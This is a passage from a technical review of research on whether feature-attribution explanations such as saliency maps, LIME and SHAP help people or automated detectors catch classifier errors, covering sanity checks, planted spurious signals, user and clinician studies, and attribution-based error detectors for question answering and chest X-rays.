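This is a large change, but nearly half the students had already thought of the background, and no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations.

The students judged the classifier as a whole. If the ten photographs showed five of each animal, the classifier said "wolf" five times because of snow, and four of those answers were right. As with the word "Posting", rejecting every answer that relied on the misleading cue would discard correct answers along with wrong ones. Here it would discard four correct answers to catch one error, and it would miss the other error, the wolf without snow.

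### Bugs in the data, the model and the input

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) covers a wider range of faults. It tests 15 attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, on image classifiers. A gradient measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the real image.

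| Where the bug enters | What the researchers did | What the attributions showed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Training data | Gave 10% of images the wrong label | Little visible difference |
| Model | Replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer | Some methods barely responded |
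| Input at test time | Gave pictures of clothes to models trained on other things | Often little visible difference |

The classifier did rely on the background, since it got 97% of pictures right when they showed only sky or bamboo. Adebayo and colleagues compared each method's attributions with an ideal map that gives all the importance to the background. They used structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 on a more lenient comparison. However, the ideal map in that comparison was weighted by the method's own attribution for an empty background, so the score partly measures how similar a method's attributions are to each other.

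The mislabelled images are a closer match to the problem of catching a single wrong answer, because the fault concerns particular images. For each one, Adebayo and colleagues compared the attribution maps from two models, one that had learned the correct label and one that had learned the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a person looking at the maps would have little chance of noticing the difference.

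The pictures of clothes show that a visual check can be misleading. For plain gradients, the map from a model trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.70 to the map from a model trained on clothes. Both maps traced the shape of the garment, but their rank correlation, which compares the order of importance of the pixels, was about zero.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, predictions and attributions, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, depending on the attribution method, and 2 or 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that this model's attributions highlighted unexpected areas, but some recommended it anyway.

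Participants rejected the models with other bugs more firmly. A model trained with wrong labels got median ratings of 1 or 2. But participants mostly said they rejected these models because the predictions were wrong. They knew enough about dogs to see this, whereas someone who needs help finding errors usually can't tell that a prediction is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely more on attributions in a field they know less about.

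### Replacing the weights with random numbers

The model bug is a version of the weight-randomization test, which Adebayo and others introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is an attribution drawn as an image. The test replaces a network's weights with random numbers. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so an attribution that helps with debugging should change when the weights do.

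A model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the gradient (w₁, w₂) with respect to its inputs. If training produced weights of 3 and 0, the gradient correctly shows that only x₁ matters. Replacing those weights with random values of −1 and 2 changes the gradient to (−1, 2), so the gradient passes the test. A method that always highlighted the larger input would fail because it would give the same explanation for both models.

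For a deep network, researchers randomize the layer nearest the output, then the next one as well, until no trained weights remain. They also randomize one layer at a time while keeping the others. After each step they compare the new maps with the original ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a companion test that compares maps from a normally trained model with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. It names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose maps did not depend on what the model had learned. Guided backpropagation calculates something like a gradient but discards negative values as it works back from the output to the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by a Grad-CAM heat map.

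Later work partly supports this verdict. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues found that several methods that alter the backward calculation were insensitive to the higher layers of an ImageNet network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unaltered responds to random weights.

However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that whether a method passes depends on the images. It used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for a trained network looked different from those for a random one, so it passed. The number of objects may matter because a map that traces the outline of a single object looks much the same whatever the network has learned. A method that fails the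 original test may therefore still respond to the model in other settings.

Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because a network with random weights gets almost everything wrong, and its low accuracy would reveal the fault without any explanation. The test also doesn't compare the attributions for a single model's right and wrong answers.

### Faults that nobody suspects

People looking for a fault in a model often don't know what it is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give the example of an engineer who receives a model meant to detect arthritis in knee X-rays, but the model relies on a hospital's tag in the image. They planted three such signals (a tag, stripes and a blurred background) in classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. Each signal appeared with only one class.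 To test whether a model relied on a signal, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes. They called the model flawed if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the signal's class, and sound if fewer than 10% switched whichever signal they added.

All four attribution methods tested could highlight the tag, but they often did so even when the model didn't use it. The table gives the average similarity between each method's map of a tagged image and a map that highlights only the tag.

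| Model and images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound, hand X-rays | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed, dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Sound, dog breeds | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

In dog-breed classification, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the sound model than for the flawed one, so a highlighted tag would give an engineer little reason to conclude that the model relied on it.

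The researchers also compared the maps of flawed and sound models on images without the tag, which may be all the engineer has. On hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods. They count this as weak similarity by their rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But the engineer has only one model, and if the tag is absent, nothing in that model's map would point to it. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

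Another method, TCAV, measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It raised fewer false alarms than the attributions and detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but it couldn't detect a concept that nobody had thought to test.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some of them knew there might be spurious signals. These are the median ratings out of 5.

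| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works without a warning. This conclusion seems slightly harsh, because SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4, although a drop to 3 would not be enough to keep a defective model out of a hospital.

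*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges this conclusion. It argues that the similarity scores are hard to interpret and proposes a measure that can be compared across types of explanation. By that measure, explanations often contain substantial information about a model's reliance on spurious signals, but in a form that people often can't perceive. A program might be able to use that information.

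### Attributions follow what stands out

Attributions may highlight harmless tags partly because tags stand out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. They trained some networks on photographs where a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped distinguish the two. For other networks, the watermark appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. A third group was trained without watermarks.

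The networks trained with the informative watermark relied on it. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on photographs like those in training but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. If attributions reflected this reliance, they should have given the watermark far more importance in these networks than in the others.

They gave it only slightly more importance. In all three groups, pixels under the watermark got about twice the average importance when it was present and about average importance when it was absent. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance across the five attribution methods Clark and colleagues used. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The networks that had never seen the watermark gave it the most importance.

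A simple edge detector, which has no access to the network, also highlighted the watermark. Some methods seemed to respond mostly to large pixel values. Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had high values, without changing how the pictures looked. Two of the five methods then gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

Even a faithful attribution may give some importance to a harmless, uninformative watermark, because a good network might use the watermark's pixels to work out what lies beneath it. The study covers only a few methods based on gradients or similar backward calculations, with default settings, and does not include LIME or Grad-CAM. But it suggests that a heat map that strongly highlights a watermark, which researchers have sometimes taken as proof of a shortcut, needs a second test, such as removing the watermark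 and checking whether the predictions change.

### Guessing ages with a model's help

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), 1,058 online workers guessed people's ages from photographs. Chu and colleagues randomly assigned them to different kinds of help, with about 83 people and 830 guesses for each kind. Every group that received help saw the same model's predictions, so only the rest of the display differed. The good explanations were Integrated Gradients maps of that model, and they highlighted details such as the area around the eyes. One set of faulty explanations came from a different model that had learned to use the background, and another was random highlights near the edge of the picture.

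| What people saw with the photograph | Average error, years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Model's prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and good explanation | 8.0 |
| Prediction and explanation from the flawed model | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random highlights | 8.7 |
| Range of the model's three most likely ages | 8.0 |

Seeing the model's prediction helped people, but adding an explanation of any kind made no statistically significant difference. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's. Faulty explanations did not significantly reduce that trust, even where the model was inaccurate. Asked whether the explanations were reasonable and easy to understand, people rated the good ones 5.37 out of 7 on average and the random ones 4.71. One participant wrote that the model did a poor job of recognizing the face but that the ages sounded mostly right.

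Faulty explanations may still have an effect. Random highlights could have moved people's guesses up to about 1.5 years further from the model's and still be consistent with the confidence interval, and that would be a sizeable change.

The range is a crude uncertainty estimate. Showing the model's prediction tended to make people less accurate when they would have been accurate without it and the model was not. Of the three best kinds of help (the range, the good explanation, and a display that gave the model a name and a face), only the range did no statistically significant harm in these cases. The differences between the three were not significant, so this is only a hint that uncertainty estimates are more useful than explanations.

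### Predicting what the model will answer

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured how well people understood a model by asking them to predict its answers. They recruited 1,150 online workers and assigned about 30 to each condition. In each of three rounds, the workers studied five images and the model's answers to them, with or without attributions, and then predicted its answers for seven new images shown without attributions. There were two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time.

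The tasks were to distinguish huskies from wolves, with a model that relied on the background; to tell two plant families apart by their leaves; and to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, with a standard ImageNet network. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the last round.

| Task | No explanation | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
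| Leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

Over all three rounds, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM were both significantly better than no explanation for the huskies and wolves. For the leaves, SmoothGrad was significantly better than no explanation, but Grad-CAM was not. None of the six methods tested by Colin and colleagues helped with the foxes.

The model was wrong on half the images in each animal task, so both tasks come close to testing failure prediction. Anyone who recognizes the animal and can predict the model's answer also knows whether the model will be wrong. In the husky and wolf task, people learned a simple rule from a few explanations and used it to predict errors on new photographs. This is the clearest evidence that finding a systematic fault can help people catch individual errors. But the rule worked because one visible feature accounted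 for the model's behaviour. The fox classifier's ordinary errors had no such obvious cause.

Colin and colleagues suggest that attributions failed on the foxes because they show which part of an image affected the model's output, but not which feature of that part mattered. If an ear is highlighted, people still can't tell which ear shape leads the model to classify the animal as a kit fox. Consistent with this, attributions were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. A standard measure of faithfulness, based on how much the model's score drops when the most important pixels are removed, did not predict which methods would help people. Some of the most faithful methods by this measure were among the least useful.

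### Accepting advice, right or wrong

An explanation can improve people's accuracy without helping them spot the model's errors. Suppose people are right 70% of the time alone and a model is right 90% of the time. If explanations persuaded everyone to accept every answer, accuracy would rise to 90%, but nobody would catch any of the model's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the model alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the person working with the model.

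Bansal and colleagues used models about as accurate as the participants, on three tasks that included judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law school admission questions. People and models together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Clinicians seem to have similar difficulty. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 457 clinicians to see a model's predictions with or without explanations, which were heat maps on the chest X-ray. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that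 tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Help from the model | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard prediction | +2.9 |
| Standard prediction and explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 |
| Biased prediction and explanation | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased predictions, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were without the model.

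Other medical studies give little reason to expect more from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews about 51 studies and rates only eight as having a low risk of bias. In one study it covers, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well, but the last increase was not significant. In another, 118 people without medical training preferred counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. These explanations improved understanding, satisfaction and trust more than LIME did, though more trust is only an improvement if the model is right.

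*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so the more closely clinicians followed the advice, the more accurate they were. The study therefore can't show whether the explanations would have helped them reject bad advice. According to its discussion section, wrong advice could impair their performance.

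### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

The most favourable evidence comes from tasks where an explanation lets people verify the answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. People can easily check the answer to a small maze without help. Checking takes more work in a large maze, but an explanation that highlights the path lets them see quickly whether it runs through a wall.

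In five experiments with 731 people in total, people solving hard mazes generally accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw an easy-to-follow explanation than when they saw the answer alone. Explanations that were hard to check tended to help less. Paying people more for correct answers also tended to reduce overreliance.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a person and an AI together do better than either would alone only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. A highlighted path through a maze does this because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A heat map on an X-ray shows a doctor where the model found its evidence, but the doctor still has to read the X-ray to know whether the diagnosis is right.

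## Error detectors built from feature attributions

People often overlook errors that an attribution might reveal, but a program could check every attribution for patterns they miss. Such an error detector uses numbers from the attribution, usually along with the model's confidence, to predict whether the answer is wrong. Researchers train it on answers they have already checked.

### What an attribution has to add

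An attribution helps to find errors only if, among predictions with equal confidence, it still separates right answers from wrong ones. Let c be the confidence and a be some number that summarizes the attribution. For at least some values of c and a, we need

P(right | c, a) ≠ P(right | c)

A summary can look useful without meeting this condition. Suppose an image classifier makes 200 predictions, and each heat map is either concentrated on the object or scattered across the picture.

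| Confidence | Right, concentrated map | Right, scattered map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| 0.6 | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| Both | 84 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

Predictions with concentrated maps are right more often overall than those with scattered maps. But at a confidence of 0.9, predictions with either kind of map are 90% accurate, and at 0.6 both are 60% accurate, so the maps add no information beyond the confidence. The maps would help if, at 0.9, 76 of 80 predictions with concentrated maps were correct (95%) but only 14 of 20 with scattered maps (70%).

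A difference like this is grouping loss, so an attribution can only help where the confidence score has grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found it mostly on shifted inputs, so data from a new hospital or a new kind of question would be good for testing attributions.

An attribution is computed from the model and the input, so it can't contain information that they lack. It may still put that information in a form that a small detector can learn to use from a few hundred checked answers. Researchers can test this by fitting one detector with the attribution and one without it, then comparing them on new cases. Both detectors should also get simple facts about the input, such as its length. Otherwise the attribution might improve detection only because it reflects those facts.

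### A map that averages to the score

For some networks, part of the heat map is redundant by construction. Many image networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map A₁, …, A_K in the last convolutional layer with its average. The score z for a class is a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant b:

z = w₁ × mean(A₁) + … + w_K × mean(A_K) + b

The class activation map uses the same weights at each position (u, v) of the grid, before any averaging:

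M(u, v) = w₁ × A₁(u, v) + … + w_K × A_K(u, v)

Averaging M over all positions gives the weighted sum of the averages, so

mean(M) = z − b

Here is a network with two feature maps on a grid of four cells, with weights of 3 and −1 and b = 0.5.

| Cell | A₁ | A₂ | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 |

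The score is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the map averages 2. For networks of this kind, Grad-CAM gives the same map up to a constant factor, except that it sets negative values to zero. The exact equality then no longer holds (the positive values here average 2.5), but the map still comes from the same evidence as the score.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude that such a map is a spatial rearrangement of the evidence in the score and not an independent measurement. The map's total strength therefore adds no information beyond the score. The location of the evidence still might, because the same evidence in a different place would give the same score. Similarly, SHAP values sum to the difference between the score and a baseline, so only the way they divide that total can add information.

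### Attributions summed by word type

The best evidence for attribution-based detectors comes from Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* They trained the language model RoBERTa on SQuAD, a dataset of questions that are answered by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. They then used the model on three other datasets. Adversarial SQuAD adds a sentence to each passage that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with web text, and many HotpotQA questions require several steps of reasoning.

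LIME gave each word of the question and passage an attribution, a number for its influence on the answer. Ye and Durrett labelled each word by part of speech and location (question, passage or answer), then added up the attributions for each combination. One resulting feature is the total attribution to proper nouns in the question. If those proper nouns are "Paris", with an attribution of 0.30, and "Eiffel", with 0.15, the feature is 0.45.

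A random forest, trained on 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, predicted whether the model's answer was right. It used 163 features: 78 sums of attributions, 78 matching features that described the words without attributions, the probabilities of the model's top five answers, and the lengths of the passage and answer. A second forest used the same features except the attribution sums, so the difference in performance between the two measures what the explanations added.

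The results are averages over 20 random splits of the data. They use F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The area under the coverage-F1 curve, where higher is better, is the average F1 as the share of questions answered varies, with the most confident answers kept first.

| Confidence score | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
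| Largest probability | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Forest, probabilities and lengths | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Forest, plus word types | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| Forest, plus SHAP attributions | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| Forest, plus LIME attributions | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

The LIME attributions raised the area by more than 6 points on adversarial SQuAD but by only 1.1 on TriviaQA and 1.6 on HotpotQA. On adversarial SQuAD, the quarter of answers that the LIME forest rated highest had an average F1 of 92.3, about the same as the model's F1 on ordinary SQuAD. The top quarter averaged 82.9 without attributions and 72.4 when ranked by the largest probability.

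The gain may be large because the added sentence usually contains the wrong name, so a model that relies on the names in the question is less likely to be misled by it. Consistent with this, attribution to proper nouns in the question was among the forest's most important features. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the most important feature was the model's top probability.

However, some of the gain may come from the extra model runs that the explanations require. Both LIME and SHAP need the model's output on many altered copies of each question (2,048 in this case), and the three confidence scores without attributions did not use these outputs. Counting how often the answer stayed the same across the copies might have captured some of the same information.

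Ye and Durrett also tested two tasks that compare a pair of sentences, where attributions raised the detector's accuracy from 74.0% to 75.0% and from 71.8% to 73.6%. These results are less relevant to error detection because the detector had in effect learned the new tasks from its 500 examples. Both tasks have two possible answers, so predicting whether the model is wrong is equivalent to predicting the right answer, and the original model was right only 50.5% and 57.2% of the time.

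Labelled examples can also improve the model itself. Fine-tuning the question-answering model on the same 500 examples, and using its own probability as the confidence score, raised the area on adversarial SQuAD to 92.7, compared with 83.9 for the detector. The fine-tuned model also did better on HotpotQA (82.5 against 78.2), but slightly worse on TriviaQA (77.6 against 78.7). The detector therefore makes most sense when a company sells access to a model but doesn't release its weights.

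A detector trained on one dataset did not always work on another. The LIME forest trained on HotpotQA scored 77.9 on TriviaQA, slightly better than the largest probability. But the one trained on adversarial SQuAD scored 71.4 on HotpotQA, where the largest probability scored 75.7.

The results were better when ordinary SQuAD questions made up half of both the training and the test examples. A LIME forest trained on SQuAD and TriviaQA scored 90.9 on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial SQuAD, compared with 85.3 without attributions. Its training data included no adversarial questions, so some of what it learned about attributions did transfer to them.

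### Heat maps at three hospital sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps can identify errors when a chest X-ray classifier is used at a new hospital. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on other NIH X-rays, on the CheXpert collection from Stanford and on VinDr-CXR, which comes from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network classified up to 12 findings per X-ray, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

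Each network flagged a finding when its predicted probability for that finding exceeded a threshold chosen on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and site, so a way to identify the wrong ones would be useful. The main confidence score was the decision margin, the distance between the logits of the predicted probability and the threshold. For example, a probability of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 gives a margin of 0 − (−0.85) = 0.85.

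The test reduced each heat map to a number called anatomical enrichment, which is the share of the attribution that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers half the image and receives 80% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.6. Attribution spread evenly over the image gives an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image adjusts for differences in how hospitals frame X-rays.

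To measure what the maps add, Chapagai and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions to the decisions for half of the NIH test patients. The first used the margin and the difference between the network's outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. The second also used enrichment. They compared the two on the remaining NIH patients and the other sites. The table gives failure AUROC for flagged findings, using Grad-CAM maps.

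| Network and site | Margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, VinDr-CXR | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Transformer, CheXpert | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, VinDr-CXR | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was nearly uninformative in five of the six cases. The 95% confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site, so the analysis is unlikely to have missed a useful effect. The margin was only a modest signal, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

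Replacing the weights of the final layer with random values changed the maps completely, so the maps depended on what the networks had learned. But maps for wrong flags were usually about as concentrated on the chest as maps for right ones. A confident false alarm for pneumonia rests on something in the lungs that resembles pneumonia, so the map highlights the lungs whether the flag is right or wrong.

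#### The weight that pointed the wrong way

Enrichment was informative for the DenseNet at VinDr-CXR, but adding it made the detector worse there because the detector's regression had been fitted at NIH. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at a given confidence, so the regression gave enrichment a weight of −0.07. At VinDr-CXR, flags with more concentrated maps were more likely to be correct, and a regression fitted there gave enrichment a weight of +0.35.

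Much of this reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. At VinDr-CXR, DenseNet maps had a median enrichment of about 1.9 for an enlarged heart and 1.3 for infiltration, a vague term for patches of abnormal density in the lungs. The network flagged infiltration on 195 X-rays there, but only 58 X-rays at the site had it, so at least 137 flags were wrong. Enrichment can therefore separate right from wrong flags across all findings just because it differs between findings. Within individual findings, enrichment had a median failure AUROC of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 at VinDr-CXR.

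LIME and SHAP maps of the DenseNet changed in the same direction between the two sites, so the reversal is not specific to Grad-CAM. A change in the maps between hospitals can show that the inputs are different without showing that the answers are worse. At CheXpert, the DenseNet's maps were less concentrated for five of six findings, but the transformer's maps became more concentrated overall. At VinDr-CXR, the DenseNet's maps were less concentrated for four of ten findings, even though the network distinguished healthy from diseased patients better there than at NIH.

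#### Missed findings and local labels

A network can also fail by missing a disease. Among the findings that the DenseNet did not flag, missed diseases had more concentrated maps than correct negatives. Enrichment had a failure AUROC of 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at CheXpert and 0.221 at VinDr-CXR, where values below 0.5 mean that higher enrichment went with misses. Most of the missed diseases had a clear patch of evidence that was not quite strong enough to reach the threshold. The margin already captured most of this, and with the weights learned at NIH, enrichment added at most 0.008 for either network.

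Chapagai and colleagues then refitted the regressions with labels from each site and tested them on patients left out of the fitting. For wrong flags, enrichment still did not reliably help at any site. For missed findings, it raised failure AUROC at CheXpert by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer, and at VinDr-CXR by 0.024 for the DenseNet. The confidence intervals for these three gains exclude zero, but the refitting was not part of the original plan and the results need confirmation on other data.

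Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital with enough labels to refit a detector would do better to use them to reset the DenseNet's thresholds. The DenseNet detected 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) in the NIH data but only 0.8% in the CheXpert data, although it still generally scored patients with edema higher than patients without it. A lower threshold would therefore recover many of the missed cases.

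The study has other limitations. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some apparent false alarms were probably real findings that the labels missed. But radiologists labelled the X-rays at the other two sites, and the result was much the same. The study also summarized each map with a single number, and a different summary might work better.

### Why the two studies disagree

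The most obvious difference is that the question-answering detector learned from 500 labelled examples of the new dataset, while the main hospital test used labels only from NIH. This can't be the whole explanation, because enrichment was not useful for detecting wrong flags even with local labels. But both studies suggest that a detector needs labels from the data it will be used on. Without them, the forest trained on adversarial SQuAD and the regression trained at NIH both did worse elsewhere than confidence scores that ignored the attributions.

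The attribution features also differed greatly. Seventy-eight sums over word types can represent specific patterns, such as an answer that ignores the names in the question. Enrichment only measures whether the evidence lies on the chest. If the network diagnoses an enlarged heart from a shadow at the top of a lung, the attribution map highlights the wrong place but still has high enrichment. Separate sums for the heart and each part of the lungs, fitted to each finding with local labels, would be closer to what Ye and Durrett did.

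Error detectors may be easier to build from attributions for text than for images, because a program can look up a word's meaning and grammatical role. A highlighted patch of an X-ray doesn't show which feature within the patch mattered. Colin and colleagues noted the same problem with images of foxes.

How much attributions help also depends on how well the confidence score already predicts errors. On adversarial SQuAD, the model's average F1 was 68.0, and keeping only the quarter of answers with the highest probability raised it to just 72.4. Almost any relevant feature could improve on that. On TriviaQA, the same selection raised F1 from 62.1 to 82.1, and attributions added much less. But attributions don't always help when the baseline is weak, since the margin was far from perfect at all three hospital sites.

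The studies' findings are more alike than their headline results. The large gain came from a dataset where every question had the same artificial trap and the features happened to reveal it. The gains were small on the two natural datasets, and on X-rays they were absent or limited to missed findings. The planted-fault experiments showed a similar pattern.

### Disagreement with a second model

Some systems explain each failure but don't use the explanation to detect it. *DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) trains a second image classifier and treats its disagreement with the original as a warning. The language model GPT-3 first lists visible attributes of each class, such as whiskers for a cat. The second classifier then takes features from an early layer of the original and learns to match each image to the attributes of its class. It compares images with text using CLIP,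 a model trained on pictures and their captions.

The disagreement score is the cross-entropy between the two models' class probabilities. If the original gives a cat 0.9 and a dog 0.1, and the second model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the score is

−(0.9 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2) = 0.36

If the second model gives 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the score rises to 1.47. The score also rises when the original model is uncertain, so it doesn't measure disagreement alone. Two models that both give 0.5 and 0.5 agree perfectly but get a score of 0.69.

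DECIDER has two versions, one that uses the average match with a class's attributes and one that uses the best match. Subramanyam and colleagues compared it with softmax confidence, entropy and the energy score, which combines the logits of all classes. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient to measure how well flags matched actual errors. It is 0 for random flags and 1 for perfect ones.

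| Images | Softmax | Entropy | Energy | DECIDER, average | DECIDER, best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.494 | 0.514 | 0.475 | 0.527 | 0.529 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.359 | 0.377 | 0.358 | 0.401 | 0.402 |
| Water and land birds | 0.242 | 0.283 | 0.281 | 0.358 | 0.460 |
| Blond or other hair | 0.363 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.493 | 0.374 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.332 | 0.340 | 0.343 | 0.544 | 0.553 |

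The improvement was small on CIFAR-100 and large on some of the datasets whose training data was deliberately biased. In the bird images, the type of bird was correlated with the background, and the cat and dog classifier was trained on three times as many dogs as cats. The second model uses outside information about what birds, cats and dogs look like, so it can plausibly add information that the original model's confidence lacks. Disagreement among five ordinary networks, which lack this outside information, worked less well on the three biased datasets.

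These figures depend on the cut-offs as well as the ranking. With two classes, entropy falls as the larger probability rises, so entropy and softmax confidence rank images identically. Yet on the bird images entropy scored 0.283 and caught 49% of the errors, while softmax scored 0.242 and caught 32%. Only the choice of cut-offs can explain this difference. It might also explain some of DECIDER's advantage, and failure AUROC would have avoided the problem. Which version of DECIDER did better also varied by dataset, and on hair colour the best-match version barely improved on the energy score.

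After detecting an error, the method explains it by reducing the weight of different attributes in the second model until its probabilities match the original's. When the original model classified a cat as a dog, the method reduced the weight of "thin whiskers", which suggests that the original gave them too little weight. But the adjusted weights describe the second model, and several sets of weights might reproduce the same wrong answer, so the explanation is only a hypothesis about the original model's mistake.

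*Exploiting Explanations to Detect Misclassifications of Deep Learning Models* instead uses explanations as the detector's input. The images are drone photographs of power grids, and experts would find it tedious to check an explanation for each one. An anomaly detection algorithm learns to distinguish the explanations of correctly classified images from those of misclassified ones. This could work if the classifier's mistakes come from relying on the wrong part of the image, such as the vegetation behind a pylon. It would miss mistakes in which the classifier relies on the right component but still misclassifies it, as the X-ray networks often did.

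### Explanations learned from little data

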